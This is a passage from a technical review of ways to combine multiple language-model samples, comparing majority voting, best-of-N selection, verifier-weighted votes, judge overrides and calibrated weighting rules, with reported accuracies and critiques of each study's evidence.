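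A stricter threshold doesn't always make the remaining overrides more reliable. With the eight answers fixed, raising the threshold can only remove overrides, so regressions can fall just because the method changes fewer answers. For the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven answers agreed, compared with 54% when all eight did. But the unanimous overrides came from only five questions, so this drop is weak evidence of a real decline.

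### The stronger model's own vote

More accurate helpers brought the largest gains over the original vote, but anyone who can run the helper could also use it alone. Ma and Zhang therefore compared each combination with votes over the helper's own solutions. The table shows the three pairings with a more accurate helper. It uses a threshold of five, which gave the highest combined accuracy for each pairing.

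| Original model and helper | Original model's vote (16) | Combined (16 + 8) | Helper's vote (8) | Helper's vote (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b | 69.6 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| R1-8B, Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 84.2 |

With R1-8B as the original model, overriding raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points, but accuracy remained slightly below that of a vote over the same eight helper solutions. The 16 solutions from R1-8B therefore used extra compute without improving on the helper's vote. Only the pairing of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B scored higher than its helper alone. At the best of four thresholds, it led the eight-solution vote by 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +4.7.

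Using the weaker model as the helper showed no clear gain either. Accuracy changed by −2.0 to +0.9 points relative to the stronger model's own vote, and every interval included zero. The intervals are wide enough that an advantage of a few points remains possible.

A paper that tests a strong verifier on a weaker model's solutions needs the same comparison, because the verifier might do better by solving the problems itself.

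### Judges that choose among the candidates

Ma and Zhang also tested verifiers and judges, under an earlier protocol that applied them only where fewer than 80% of the samples agreed. Each model judged its own five leading answers four times. One rule overrode the vote only if the model rejected the original answer every time and accepted one alternative every time. It raised accuracy by just 0.1 points on each of two sets of questions. A looser rule overrode 12 votes, six of them based on one favourable verdict each.

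When a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, chose among R1-8B's five leading answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 points on the development questions. Ma and Zhang give no score for gpt-oss-120b's own vote on these questions, so it is unclear whether judging was the best use of that model.

On GPQA Diamond, R1-8B read its candidate answers and solved the question again. It overrode the majority in 13 of 792 votes, each time replacing a wrong answer with a correct one, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Each question appeared in four of these votes, so the 13 corrections may come from fewer than 13 questions.

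Other studies also found that a judge can easily do more harm than good when the vote is already accurate. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) tested several ways for a model to revise its own 24-sample vote. In one test, Qwen3-4B compared summaries of the competing answers on GSM8K, where its vote was right about 94.5% of the time. It overrode the vote 10 times, correcting one wrong answer and replacing six right answers with wrong ones. Without the safeguard that protected well-supported answers, it overrode the vote 42 times, correcting seven wrong answers and replacing 29 right ones.

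Their more successful rule keeps the original votes as evidence and adds two further counts. Let b₁ and b₂ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. The counts f₁ and f₂ come from solutions in which the model first states what the question asks, and g₁ and g₂ from solutions in which it starts from one suggested interpretation. The runner-up wins if

log[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f · log[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g · log[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)] > 0

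where r_f and r_g are the shares of attempts that ended in either of the two answers. In one example, the original vote was 18 to 4 against the correct answer, but the two further counts favoured it by 13 to 8 and 4 to 0. With 24 attempts behind the first of these counts and 4 behind the second, the sum is −1.34 + 0.39 + 1.61 = 0.66, a rescue. The last four solutions outweighed the original lead of 14 votes, so the rule can depend heavily on a very small count.

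Across three models and three mathematics tests, this rule overrode the vote in 168 of 6,267 cases, correcting 78 wrong answers and replacing 35 right ones with wrong ones. The net gain was 43 answers, or 0.7 percentage points. The rule needs roughly twice as many solutions as the original vote, but on GSM8K a larger vote would not have done as well, since a plain vote over 56 samples was no better than one over 24 for any of the three models. Cai and colleagues report no larger vote for the other two tests, which account for 24 of the net gain of 43.

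*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested overrides on votes among three different models. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions and then voted, splitting two to one on 686 of them. The minority was right in 175 of these splits. GPT-4o read the debates and decided whether to overrule the majority. It reportedly corrected 70 wrong majorities but overturned 94 correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A small statistical classifier, trained on features such as how often each side won endorsements, corrected 39 wrong majorities and overturned 9 correct ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. However, He and colleagues chose the classifier's threshold for each test using that test's labels. The best single threshold for all six tests raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

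The regression counts in this study may be too high. He et al. report that always siding with the minority would cause 511 regressions, one for every split in which the minority was wrong. That count is correct only if the majority was right in all 511 splits. The vote would then have been right about 74% of the time whether the models were split or unanimous, which is implausible. Some of the reported regressions probably replaced one wrong answer with another, in which case both methods did somewhat better than their net figures suggest.

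A method's success also depends on the ratio of correct majority answers to outvoted correct answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests a system that arranges the reasoning of several agents in a tree and examines the points where they diverge. On GSM8K, the system kept 97.3% of the correct majority answers and recovered 65.4% of the correct answers that had lost the vote. A plain language-model judge kept 89.6% and recovered 6.7%. Even at the auditing system's rates, accuracy rises only if at least one correct answer is outvoted for every 24 correct majorities. Cai and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K show about one for every 25, counting only the model's five leading answers. The same rates would give a clear gain on Ma and Zhang's questions, where there was about one for every eight.

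The largest result in favour of judges comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 81,390 pools of eight answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had the same model rank the solutions in each pool. The top-ranked answer was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the vote. The judge did better than the vote on questions where correct answers were present but not dominant, and 3.2 points worse where more than 62.5% of the model's answers, but not all, were correct. Its lead shrank as the pool grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to none with sixteen.

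Ji and colleagues probably weakened the vote by asking the model to consider a different option in each attempt. They did this to obtain varied reasoning, but it can push votes towards options the model would otherwise rarely choose. With another generator, Xiaomi's Mimo v2.5 without extended reasoning, a 16-answer vote scored only 20.3%, while the judge's pick from the same answers scored 57.7%. A vote over answers sampled without that instruction might have been much harder to beat.

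### Replacing one vote out of seven

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, isolated the effect of a single vote. Shu drew seven solutions from one model and used an answer key to mark each as correct or incorrect. The panel of seven is right if at least four are correct. Shu then replaced one of the seven marks with a mark from a second model, which Shu calls the verifier.

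Replacing one vote can change the result only if three or four of the seven votes are correct. If three are correct, the panel is wrong, and a rescue requires replacing one of the four incorrect votes with a correct one. If four are correct, a regression requires replacing one of those four with an incorrect vote. If each vote is equally likely to be replaced, the chance of replacing one from the majority is 4/7 in both cases.

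Let P₃ and P₄ be the shares of these contested panels with three and four correct votes, and a₃ and a₄ the verifier's accuracy on each. The average gain on contested panels is

G = 4/7 × [P₃ · a₃ − P₄ · (1 − a₄)]

In the first of Shu's four configurations, GPT-4o-mini supplied the seven solutions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the verifier. The problems were 190 of the harder ones in MATH500, each attempted three times. Of the 570 panels, 59 were contested, 33 with three correct votes and 26 with four. DeepSeek was right on 31 of the 33 and 20 of the 26, which gives

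G = 4/7 × [0.559 × 0.939 − 0.441 × 0.231] = +24.2 points

The formula can be simplified. P₃ · a₃ + P₄ · a₄ is the verifier's accuracy on contested panels, and P₄ is the vote's accuracy on them, so

G = 4/7 × (verifier's accuracy − vote's accuracy)

with both accuracies measured on contested panels only. In the first configuration, DeepSeek was right on 86.4% of them and the vote on 44.1%. The verifier's accuracy on all the other problems has no effect on the gain.

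| Test, panel and verifier | Contested panels | Vote's accuracy on them | Verifier's accuracy on them | Verifier's overall accuracy | Gain on contested panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59 of 570 | 44.1% | 86.4% | 86.1% | +24.2 |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 51 of 380 | 74.5% | 54.9% | 63.2% | −11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, Kimi-K2.7-Code, GPT-4.1-mini | 14 of 248 | 78.6% | 35.7% | 87.0% | −24.5 |
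| LiveCodeBench, Doubao-1.5-lite, GPT-5.4 | 36 of 240 | 66.7% | 97.2% | 98.8% | +17.5 |

The gains look large because they cover only the panels that one vote can change. Over all panels, the four changes are +2.5, −1.5, −1.4 and +2.6 points.

In the mathematics tests, the verifier seems to have solved the problems itself rather than judging the seven solutions. GPT-4o-mini was right 63% of the time as a verifier and 64% as a panel member, and DeepSeek was right 86% and 84% of the time, respectively. The relevant comparison is therefore again the stronger model's own answer. A vote over seven GPT-4o-mini solutions was right about 64% of the time, so replacing one vote would raise it to about 67%, while a single DeepSeek answer was right 86% of the time.

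Shu initially took the first configuration as evidence that a verifier should come from a different model, because adding another GPT-4o-mini answer as a control had not changed accuracy at all. But DeepSeek was also 22 points more accurate than the panel's individual solutions, so its strength could also have explained the gain. When the roles were reversed, the verifier still came from a different model but was weaker than the panel, and accuracy fell.

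Where the solutions come from may still matter in other set-ups. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verification often helped more when a model checked solutions from a different model family than when it checked its own, and that the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. The generator's strength matters too, because a verifier that catches most of a weak model's errors can miss most of a strong model's. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B recognised 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

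The third configuration shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. GPT-4.1-mini was about 87% accurate, almost exactly the same as the panel's individual programs, but it was right on only 5 of the 14 contested panels. Its errors fell mostly on the problems where one vote could change the result. Shu also took a strong verifier and replaced randomly chosen correct verdicts with wrong ones until its overall accuracy matched the panel's. This weakened verifier still gained 11.5 points on contested panels, because random errors fall on easy and contested problems alike. Shu suggests, but did not test, that concentrated errors might explain why some studies give process reward scores a negative weight.

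The third configuration is also the weakest evidence of the four. Its 14 contested panels came from only nine programming tasks, and the 95% interval that accounts for this runs from −42.9 to −5.7 points. In addition, 52 of the 300 planned runs are missing because the software could not extract a program from the output.

Nobody could use this replacement rule on new questions, since marking the votes right or wrong requires the correct answers. It also groups all wrong answers together, whereas an ordinary majority vote counts each different answer separately. Shu therefore repeated the mathematics analysis with the answers themselves instead of the marks, replacing one of the seven with the verifier's answer and counting ties as wrong. One replacement could change the result on 158 of the 570 panels in the first configuration, and DeepSeek's answer raised accuracy on these by 15.0 points.

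An extra GPT-4o-mini answer gained 4.5 points on the same panels, so some of DeepSeek's gain did not require a second model. In close votes, a model's samples tend to have scattered by chance, and a new sample is more likely to match the model's usual answer.

With the roles reversed, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to a statistically insignificant 0.9. When GPT-4o-mini was wrong, it usually gave an answer that no other panel member had given, and a single vote for a new answer rarely changes which answer wins. The experiment therefore shows that a weak verifier can do harm when its verdict counts directly for or against the correct answer, but not that it does the same harm in an ordinary majority vote.

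## Weighting votes by verifier scores

Best-of-N can overturn a large majority because of a single high score. A weighted vote makes this harder. An answer's total score is its number of votes n times its average score r̄, so answer B beats the majority answer A only if

r̄_B / r̄_A > n_A / n_B

If answer A has twice as many votes as answer B, B wins only if its solutions score more than twice as high on average. Verifier scores can therefore change the outcome of a close vote, but only a very large difference in scores can overturn a lopsided one.

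Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, proposed this rule as the "voting verifier". They drew 100 solutions per problem from each of three OpenAI models, 20 with each of five prompts that contained different worked examples. For the verifier, they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on solutions to 1,000 training questions. The table gives their results on GSM8K.

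| Generator | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

With the strongest generator, code-davinci-002, best-of-N scored 14 points below majority voting, but weighting the votes by the same verifier scores improved on majority voting by 2.3 points. The gain from weighting was larger for weaker generators, reaching 9.3 points for davinci.

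In the paper's main results, the full method with code-davinci-002 scores 5.6 points higher than a vote over 100 solutions from a single prompt, which scored 76.7%. Varying the worked examples raised the plain vote to 80.0%, so 3.3 of the 5.6 points didn't require a verifier. Using a hundred different prompts with one solution each lowered the vote to 73.0%. The abstract reports a larger improvement, from 74.4% to 83.2%, but the 74.4% is the vote of a different model, PaLM-540B, and the 83.2% doesn't match the 82.3% in the paper's results.

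The verifier helped far more on CLUTRR, a test about family relationships in short stories. With code-davinci-002, the plain vote scored 43.8%, while best-of-N and the weighted vote both scored 95.9%. The verifier had trained on 1,000 such questions and had probably learned to work out the relationships itself. It is unclear whether the verifier helped on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The weighted vote scored 79%, but Li and colleagues give the plain vote's accuracy as 75.4% in one place and 78.8% in another.

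### Voting can fail even with exact scores

As N grows, the weighted vote converges to the answer with the largest product of probability and average score, p(a) · r̄(a). Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 15% and its solutions all score 1, while one wrong answer has a probability of 40% and its solutions all score 0.5. The products are 0.15 and 0.20, so a weighted vote over many samples returns the wrong answer, even though the verifier ranks every correct solution above every wrong one. Best-of-N would return the correct answer whenever the samples included at least one correct solution.

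Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove a general version of this result. They assign each answer a true quality between 0 and 1 and assume that only one answer has quality 1. The error of a method is the expected difference between that answer's quality and the quality of the answer it returns. In the theorem the verifier is exact, so its scores equal the true qualities, and each vote counts by a weight w(r) that does not fall as the score rises. Let p be the probability of the best answer. For a method that returns one answer, the conditions are

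1/p ≥ 1 + 2 · w(1)/w(½) and N ≥ 9 · ln 4 / p

Under these conditions, there is a case where the error stays above a fixed constant no matter how many samples the method draws. If the weights are the scores themselves, w(1)/w(½) is 2, so the first condition holds when p is at most 20%. At exactly 20%, the second condition requires 63 samples. A plain vote weights all samples equally, so the first condition holds for p up to one third, where the second condition requires 38 samples.

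In the weighted vote at p = 20%, a single wrong answer of quality ½ can take the remaining 80% of the probability. Its probability times its quality is then 0.40, twice the best answer's 0.20.

The theorem describes a worst case, which for weighted votes depends on wrong answers that deserve partial credit. If every wrong answer had quality zero, as when a marker grades a mathematics problem right or wrong, exact scores would give wrong answers no weight, and a weighted vote would succeed whenever at least one sample was correct. In practice, weighted votes can still fail because real verifiers give many wrong solutions middling scores. The plain vote ignores the scores, so it fails in the worst case regardless of the wrong answers' quality.

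### Three rules for handling rare answers

Di and colleagues propose a rule, Best-of-Majority, that uses the vote count only to exclude rare answers. It discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, then returns the highest-scored answer that remains.

The argument for the threshold is that a verifier can be accurate on average and still be completely wrong about rare answers. Let ε² be the verifier's average squared error over the generator's samples. An answer with probability p contributes p times its squared error to this average, so the verifier's error on that answer can be at most ε/√p. With ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.2 on an answer that appears in 25% of samples, but it can reach 1, the whole scale, on an answer that appears in 1%. Best-of-N finds more of these rare, misjudged answers as N grows.

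Di and colleagues prove that if the threshold is three quarters of the best answer's probability p and N is large enough, the rule's error is at most the verifier's error on the best answer plus a constant multiple of ε/√p. They also prove that no rule can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. But a user doesn't know p, and a threshold set well above p will usually discard the correct answer.

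They tested the rule on MATH500 with Qwen3-4B as the generator, a 7B reward model and 500 samples per problem. They scored each answer by averaging the scores of its solutions, and their version of best-of-N picks the answer with the highest average. Best-of-N reached 83.6% accuracy, against 86.4% for majority voting. The lowest threshold they tried, 0.3% of the samples, removes only answers that occur once, and it raised accuracy to 86.0%. Most of the accuracy lost relative to majority voting therefore came from answers with a single vote. The highest threshold, which requires eight votes, gave the best result, 87.4%. That is only five more problems solved than with majority voting, and they compared the thresholds on the test problems themselves.

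Pessimistic verification, which Shi and Jin published in 2025, replaces the cut-off with a penalty that shrinks as an answer gets more votes. It subtracts α · ln N / (nₐ + 1) from the average score of an answer with nₐ votes. In the seven-sample pool, this penalty kept C from winning on its single high score.

The penalty is much larger for rare answers than for common ones. With 32 samples and α = 0.5, it is 0.87 for an answer with one vote, 0.19 for one with eight and 0.10 for one with sixteen. To beat the answer with sixteen votes, an answer with one vote needs an average score at least 0.76 higher, while an answer with eight votes needs a lead of only 0.09. In a weighted vote, the answer with eight votes would need twice the average score. Pessimistic verification therefore relies on the verifier more than a weighted vote does when both answers have many votes, but hardly at all when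 one of them has a single vote. For any answer with a fixed share of the samples, the penalty shrinks towards zero as N grows, so with enough samples the rule returns the correct answer in the earlier example, where the two answers have probabilities of 15% and 40%.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that the result of best-of-N depends on chance. In their tests on 500 multiple-choice mathematics problems, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time on about 175 of them. On such problems, the correct answer may be the most likely winner but still lose often. Their rule therefore runs many small best-of-N rounds on one pool and returns the most common winner. Each round draws m solutions at random, with replacement, from the N in the pool and picks the one with the highest score. The rounds reuse existing solutions and scores, so they take almost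 no compute.

The rounds must be much smaller than the pool. If m equalled N, the highest-scored solution would appear in about 63% of the rounds and win all of those, so the result would always match best-of-N. With N = 128 and m = √N, or about 11, that solution appears in about 8% of the rounds. Rakhsha and colleagues also choose m automatically by comparing round sizes and taking one at which the distribution of winners changes least. This had similar accuracy to setting m = √N.

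The rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which a solution's weight depends only on its rank. The solution ranked j-th wins a round with probability

((N − j + 1)/N)^m − ((N − j)/N)^m

In the seven-sample pool with m = 2, these weights are 13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 49. Answer B wins with 20, ahead of A with 16 and C with 13. With m = 1 the rule is a plain vote and returns A, and with m = 4 it returns C, as best-of-N does.

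The table shows results with 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and a 3B reward model called GRM. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test.

| Rule | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | MMLU-Pro, chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.4 | 65.6 | 52.5 | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Best-of-N | 64.0 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 77.7 |
| Weighted vote | 67.5 | 64.4 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 54.9 |
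| Majority of the Bests | 70.0 | 69.3 | 56.5 | 82.9 | 77.4 |

Majority of the Bests had the highest accuracy on four of the five tests and was 0.3 points behind best-of-N on the other. It beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations of test, generator and reward model. On MATH500, its lead over the weighted vote ranged from zero to 2.5 points across six combinations of generator and reward model.

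On CommonsenseQA, the weighted vote scored 21 points below the plain vote, probably because of the scale of the scores. Reward models trained on human preferences often give scores that can be negative. If the solutions to a question have negative scores, each extra vote lowers an answer's total, so an answer can lose because many solutions reached it. A weighted vote, unlike a rule based on ranks, needs scores that are positive and roughly proportional to the evidence.

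### A small verifier and a vote

Montgomery and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an inexpensive verifier can improve a vote. The generator was a 32B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and the verifier was a discriminative model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the verifier on problems for which ten models had produced both correct and wrong solutions, with the loss

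−(1/(|P|·|N|)) Σ_{i∈P} Σ_{j∈N} log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (λ/2) · mean(r²)

P and N are the correct and wrong solutions to one problem, and σ is the sigmoid function. The first term is small when every correct solution scores well above every wrong one. Like the successful objectives of Yuan and colleagues, it compares solutions to the same problem. The second term keeps the scores near zero. The verifier's input was only the final write-up of each solution, because the verifier was less accurate when the input also included the long preceding reasoning.

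| Rule, 32 samples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample (pass@1) | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N scored 2.9 to 5.8 points below plain majority voting on all three mathematics tests. Using the same verifier scores, weighted voting beat plain voting by 0.5 to 2.2 points, and pessimistic verification beat it by 0.8 to 2.5. These last two methods, which both combine votes with scores, differed by at most 0.6 points, so the choice between them mattered much less than keeping the votes.

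Montgomery and colleagues give 95% intervals of ±0.2 to ±0.6 points, but these cover only the random choice of 32 solutions from a larger pool. The 2.5-point lead on AIME 2025 is still less than one problem. The better evidence for the combined rules is that both led on all four tests and stayed ahead on AIME with generators of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

On AIME 2025, generating 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, and scoring them added 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2%. Generating one more solution would have taken more compute than the scoring did, so the comparison with majority voting is practically at equal compute. On one graphics processor, generation took 24 minutes and scoring took under two seconds.

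They also compared the small verifier with Heimdall, the 32B generative verifier for which Shi and Jin devised pessimistic verification. Both verifiers used a pessimistic rule, so the comparison is between two ways of producing scores. Checking 32 solutions once each with Heimdall took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, over 50% more than generating them. With one check per solution, Heimdall performed worse than the small verifier at every budget tested. With two checks per solution, its best setting, it overtook the small verifier on AIME 2025 at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes. By the paper's figures, that budget is enough for about 34 solutions with the small verifier, or eight or nine with two Heimdall checks each. As in Singhi and colleagues' experiments, written critiques were worth the compute only once further solutions added little.

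The paper's abstract says that the combined rules beat generative verification by up to 15.3 points under a fixed budget. That lead is at 13.8 minutes, which by the paper's own timings is just enough to generate one solution and have Heimdall check it twice, so there is no other solution to choose. The 15.3 points therefore mostly measure the advantage of having about 16 solutions instead of one. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall had four solutions to choose from, the lead was 2.8 points.

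### The best weight for each vote

Raw scores are a convenient choice of weights, but there is no reason to expect them to be the best one. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weights from a simple model of how votes and scores arise. Suppose a problem has m candidate answers, all equally likely to be correct before anyone looks at the samples. The generator gives the correct answer with probability q and each wrong answer with probability (1 − q)/(m − 1). Correct solutions get score r with probability density f₁(r), and wrong ones with density f₀(r). If all solutions and scores are independent, the probability of the observed answers and scores, supposing that a is correct, is

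Π_{i: ans(sᵢ) = a} q · f₁(rᵢ) × Π_{i: ans(sᵢ) ≠ a} [(1 − q)/(m − 1)] · f₀(rᵢ)

The best choice is the answer that makes this largest. Dividing it by the product of [(1 − q)/(m − 1)] · f₀(rᵢ) over all the solutions doesn't change which answer wins, because that product is the same for every a. The division cancels the second factor and leaves only the solutions that gave answer a. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum, so the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

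wᵢ = log[f₁(rᵢ)/f₀(rᵢ)] + log[q(m − 1)/(1 − q)]

The first term measures how much more often correct solutions get this score than wrong ones do. The second measures the generator's reliability and is the same for every solution to the problem. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and the rule is a plain majority vote, provided the correct answer is more common than each wrong one. If the generator does no better than guessing (q = 1/m), the second term is zero and only the scores count.

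A weight can be negative. With five candidate answers and q = 0.5, the reliability term is log 4, or 1.39. If wrong solutions get a certain low score ten times as often as correct ones, the score term is −2.30 and the weight is −0.92. Each additional solution with that score makes its answer less likely to be correct. If the weights are raw scores instead, ten solutions that score 0.1 count as much as one that scores 1.

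If a verifier's score is the true probability that a solution to this problem is correct, the formula simplifies to

wᵢ = log[rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)] + log(m − 1)

This weight is negative whenever the score is below 1/m, the chance of guessing correctly. Even an ideal verifier therefore produces negative weights for low scores, so they don't require the concentrated errors that Shu suggested as an explanation.

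To use the formula, someone has to estimate its terms from problems with known answers. Kuang and colleagues tried estimating f₁, f₀ and q directly, and also two simpler rules with a single adjustable cut-off b:

Linear: w = r − b

Logit: w = log[r/(1 − r)] − log[b/(1 − b)]

Solutions that score below the cut-off b count against their answers. In the linear rule, the best b was positive for all five generators tested, even though the search allowed negative values, which supports using negative weights. The logit rule gives some scores a negative weight at any b between 0 and 1, so its positive cut-offs are not further evidence.

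### Where the independence assumption is doubtful

Bay and Yearick found that repeated samples on one problem are nearly independent, but the derivation also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. This assumption is false for problems where the generator gives one wrong answer more often than the others, and those are the problems on which a plain vote fails.

The assumption about scores is more doubtful. Solutions that share a misreading resemble each other, so a verifier that overrates one will probably overrate the others. Suppose correct solutions get a certain score three times as often as wrong ones, and ten solutions with the same misreading all get that score. The formula multiplies the odds that their answer is correct by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the ten scores reflect a single mistake by the verifier, the factor should be closer to 3.

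The score distributions also vary from problem to problem. Kuang and colleagues found that weights fitted to the whole dataset differed greatly from the best weights for individual questions, and they couldn't train a model to predict the best weights for each question. Their estimates of q were off by more than 0.2 on average for most verifiers.

They tested how much this matters by replacing the verifier's scores with artificial ones, drawn from one distribution for correct solutions and another for wrong ones, with the same two distributions used for every question. Direct estimation then averaged 57.1%, compared with 54.9% for the ordinary weighted vote and 55.8% for the logit rule. With real scores, direct estimation usually did worse than the simpler rules. It works when its assumptions hold, but real verifiers violate them enough that a rule with one fitted number is safer.

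### What calibration gained

Kuang and colleagues tested all 35 pairings of five generators with seven process reward models. They fitted the rules on 1,000 problems from the MATH training set and tested them on other problems, with 32 solutions to each. The table covers the five verifiers with detailed results, averaged over the five generators. In the last column, the weights for each question come from the correct answers to that question, so the results are an upper limit that no user could reach.

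| Verifier | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Logit rule | Weights from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 65.9 | 68.4 |

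With Qwen-PRM800K-7B, the ordinary weighted vote beat the plain vote by only 0.3 points, and calibration added 0.2 more. An earlier version by Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), with the same title but a different split of the problems, has the same gap, with 56.1% for the weighted vote, 55.8% for the plain vote and 51.3% for best-of-N. Here a poor verifier made best-of-N less accurate than the plain vote, while weighting votes by its scores improved accuracy only slightly.

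Weighting votes by raw scores can also underuse a good verifier. Best-of-N beat the ordinary weighted vote by 1.0 points with Qwen-PRM-7B and by 1.8 points with Skywork-PRM-1.5B, and the logit rule beat both methods. The majority vote scores 59.2% in the Skywork row but 57.1% elsewhere. Majority voting doesn't use the verifier, so the Skywork figures must come from different solutions or contain an error.

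Across the five verifiers, the logit rule improved on the ordinary weighted vote by an average of 2.0 points. On MATH500, with 112 solutions per problem and only 100 problems for calibration, the average improvement was 0.8 points, ranging from −0.1 to +2.4. The test set had 300 problems, so 0.8 points is between two and three more problems solved.

The paper's main result is that, averaged over all 35 pairs, the logit rule matched the ordinary weighted vote's accuracy with 37.1% of the compute on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500. The savings are large because accuracy rises slowly in big pools, so the ordinary vote needs many more samples to match a small improvement. If the reference points are the largest pools in the paper's charts, 32 solutions for MATH and 64 for MATH500, the logit rule needed about 12 and 14. Someone who already has a large pool would gain a point or two of accuracy.

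Calibration also partly carried over to other subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B, the VersaPRM verifier and 16 solutions per question, the plain vote scored 54.6% on MMLU-Pro, the ordinary weighted vote 57.7% and the logit rule 58.8%. When Kuang and colleagues fitted the logit rule on one subject and tested it on the others, its lead over the ordinary weighted vote fell to about 0.6 points. In a smaller test on MATH500, they used the generator's own confidence as the score. The plain and weighted votes both scored 61.3%, and the logit rule scored 62.0%.

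### Using the verifier while the model writes

All of these rules choose among finished solutions, so they can't return an answer that the generator never produced. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses verifier scores during generation, then takes a plain majority vote.

The generator proposes the next step of a solution, and two models score it. The first estimates V, the probability that the step is correct. The second estimates Q, the probability that a solution continuing from this point will reach the right answer. The system accepts the step with probability (V · Q)^α, where α controls how strongly the scores count. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another. After five rejections, the system chooses one of the five at random, favoring higher scores. The system writes N solutions this way and counts their final answers.

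The system uses Q because a step can be correct without helping. With α = 1, a step that merely restates the problem might have V = 0.95 and Q = 0.2, so the system would accept it 19% of the time. A useful step with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.7 would have a 63% chance of being accepted.

This method is closely related to the weighted vote. With α = 1 and exact estimates, it produces each solution with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the verifier's score. An answer's share of the guided solutions is then proportional to p(a) · r̄(a), which also determines the winner of a large weighted vote, so the two methods would return the same answer with unlimited samples.

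Guided generation differs from weighted voting when the pool of solutions is small. Suppose the model reaches the correct answer 2% of the time, and the verifier gives correct solutions an average score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.02. A pool of 16 ordinary solutions has only a 28% chance of including a correct one, and without one the weighted vote can't succeed. About 48% of guided solutions would be correct. This example assumes a very accurate verifier. If the verifier instead favours one wrong answer, guidance will produce more copies of that answer, and the final vote can't correct the error.

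Fadeeva and colleagues tested α from 1 to 20 on five tests of mathematics, science, common sense and logic, with generators of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Their main verifier was Qwen's 7B process reward model. They report higher average accuracy and fewer generated tokens than their baselines, which include a vote weighted by the verifier's score for each finished solution. Accuracy could still be lower on some of the tests, and the token count excludes the verifiers' compute. A 7B model performs more than four times as many operations to read a token as a 1.5B generator does to write one. The guided method runs two 7B models on every proposed step, including rejected ones, while the weighted vote runs one on the finished solutions.

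The method also follows its theory only loosely. Its output has the intended distribution only when the system accepts one of the first five proposals. With α = 1, the system rejected all five in about 46% of steps. The share was higher at larger values of α but stayed below 71%.

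## Program code, where candidates share no final answer

Correct programs for the same problem rarely match as text because they can differ in variable names, order of steps and even algorithm. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, name code generation as a task where majority voting is hard to apply. But two correct programs normally give the same output on the same input, so a vote can count matching outputs instead of matching text.

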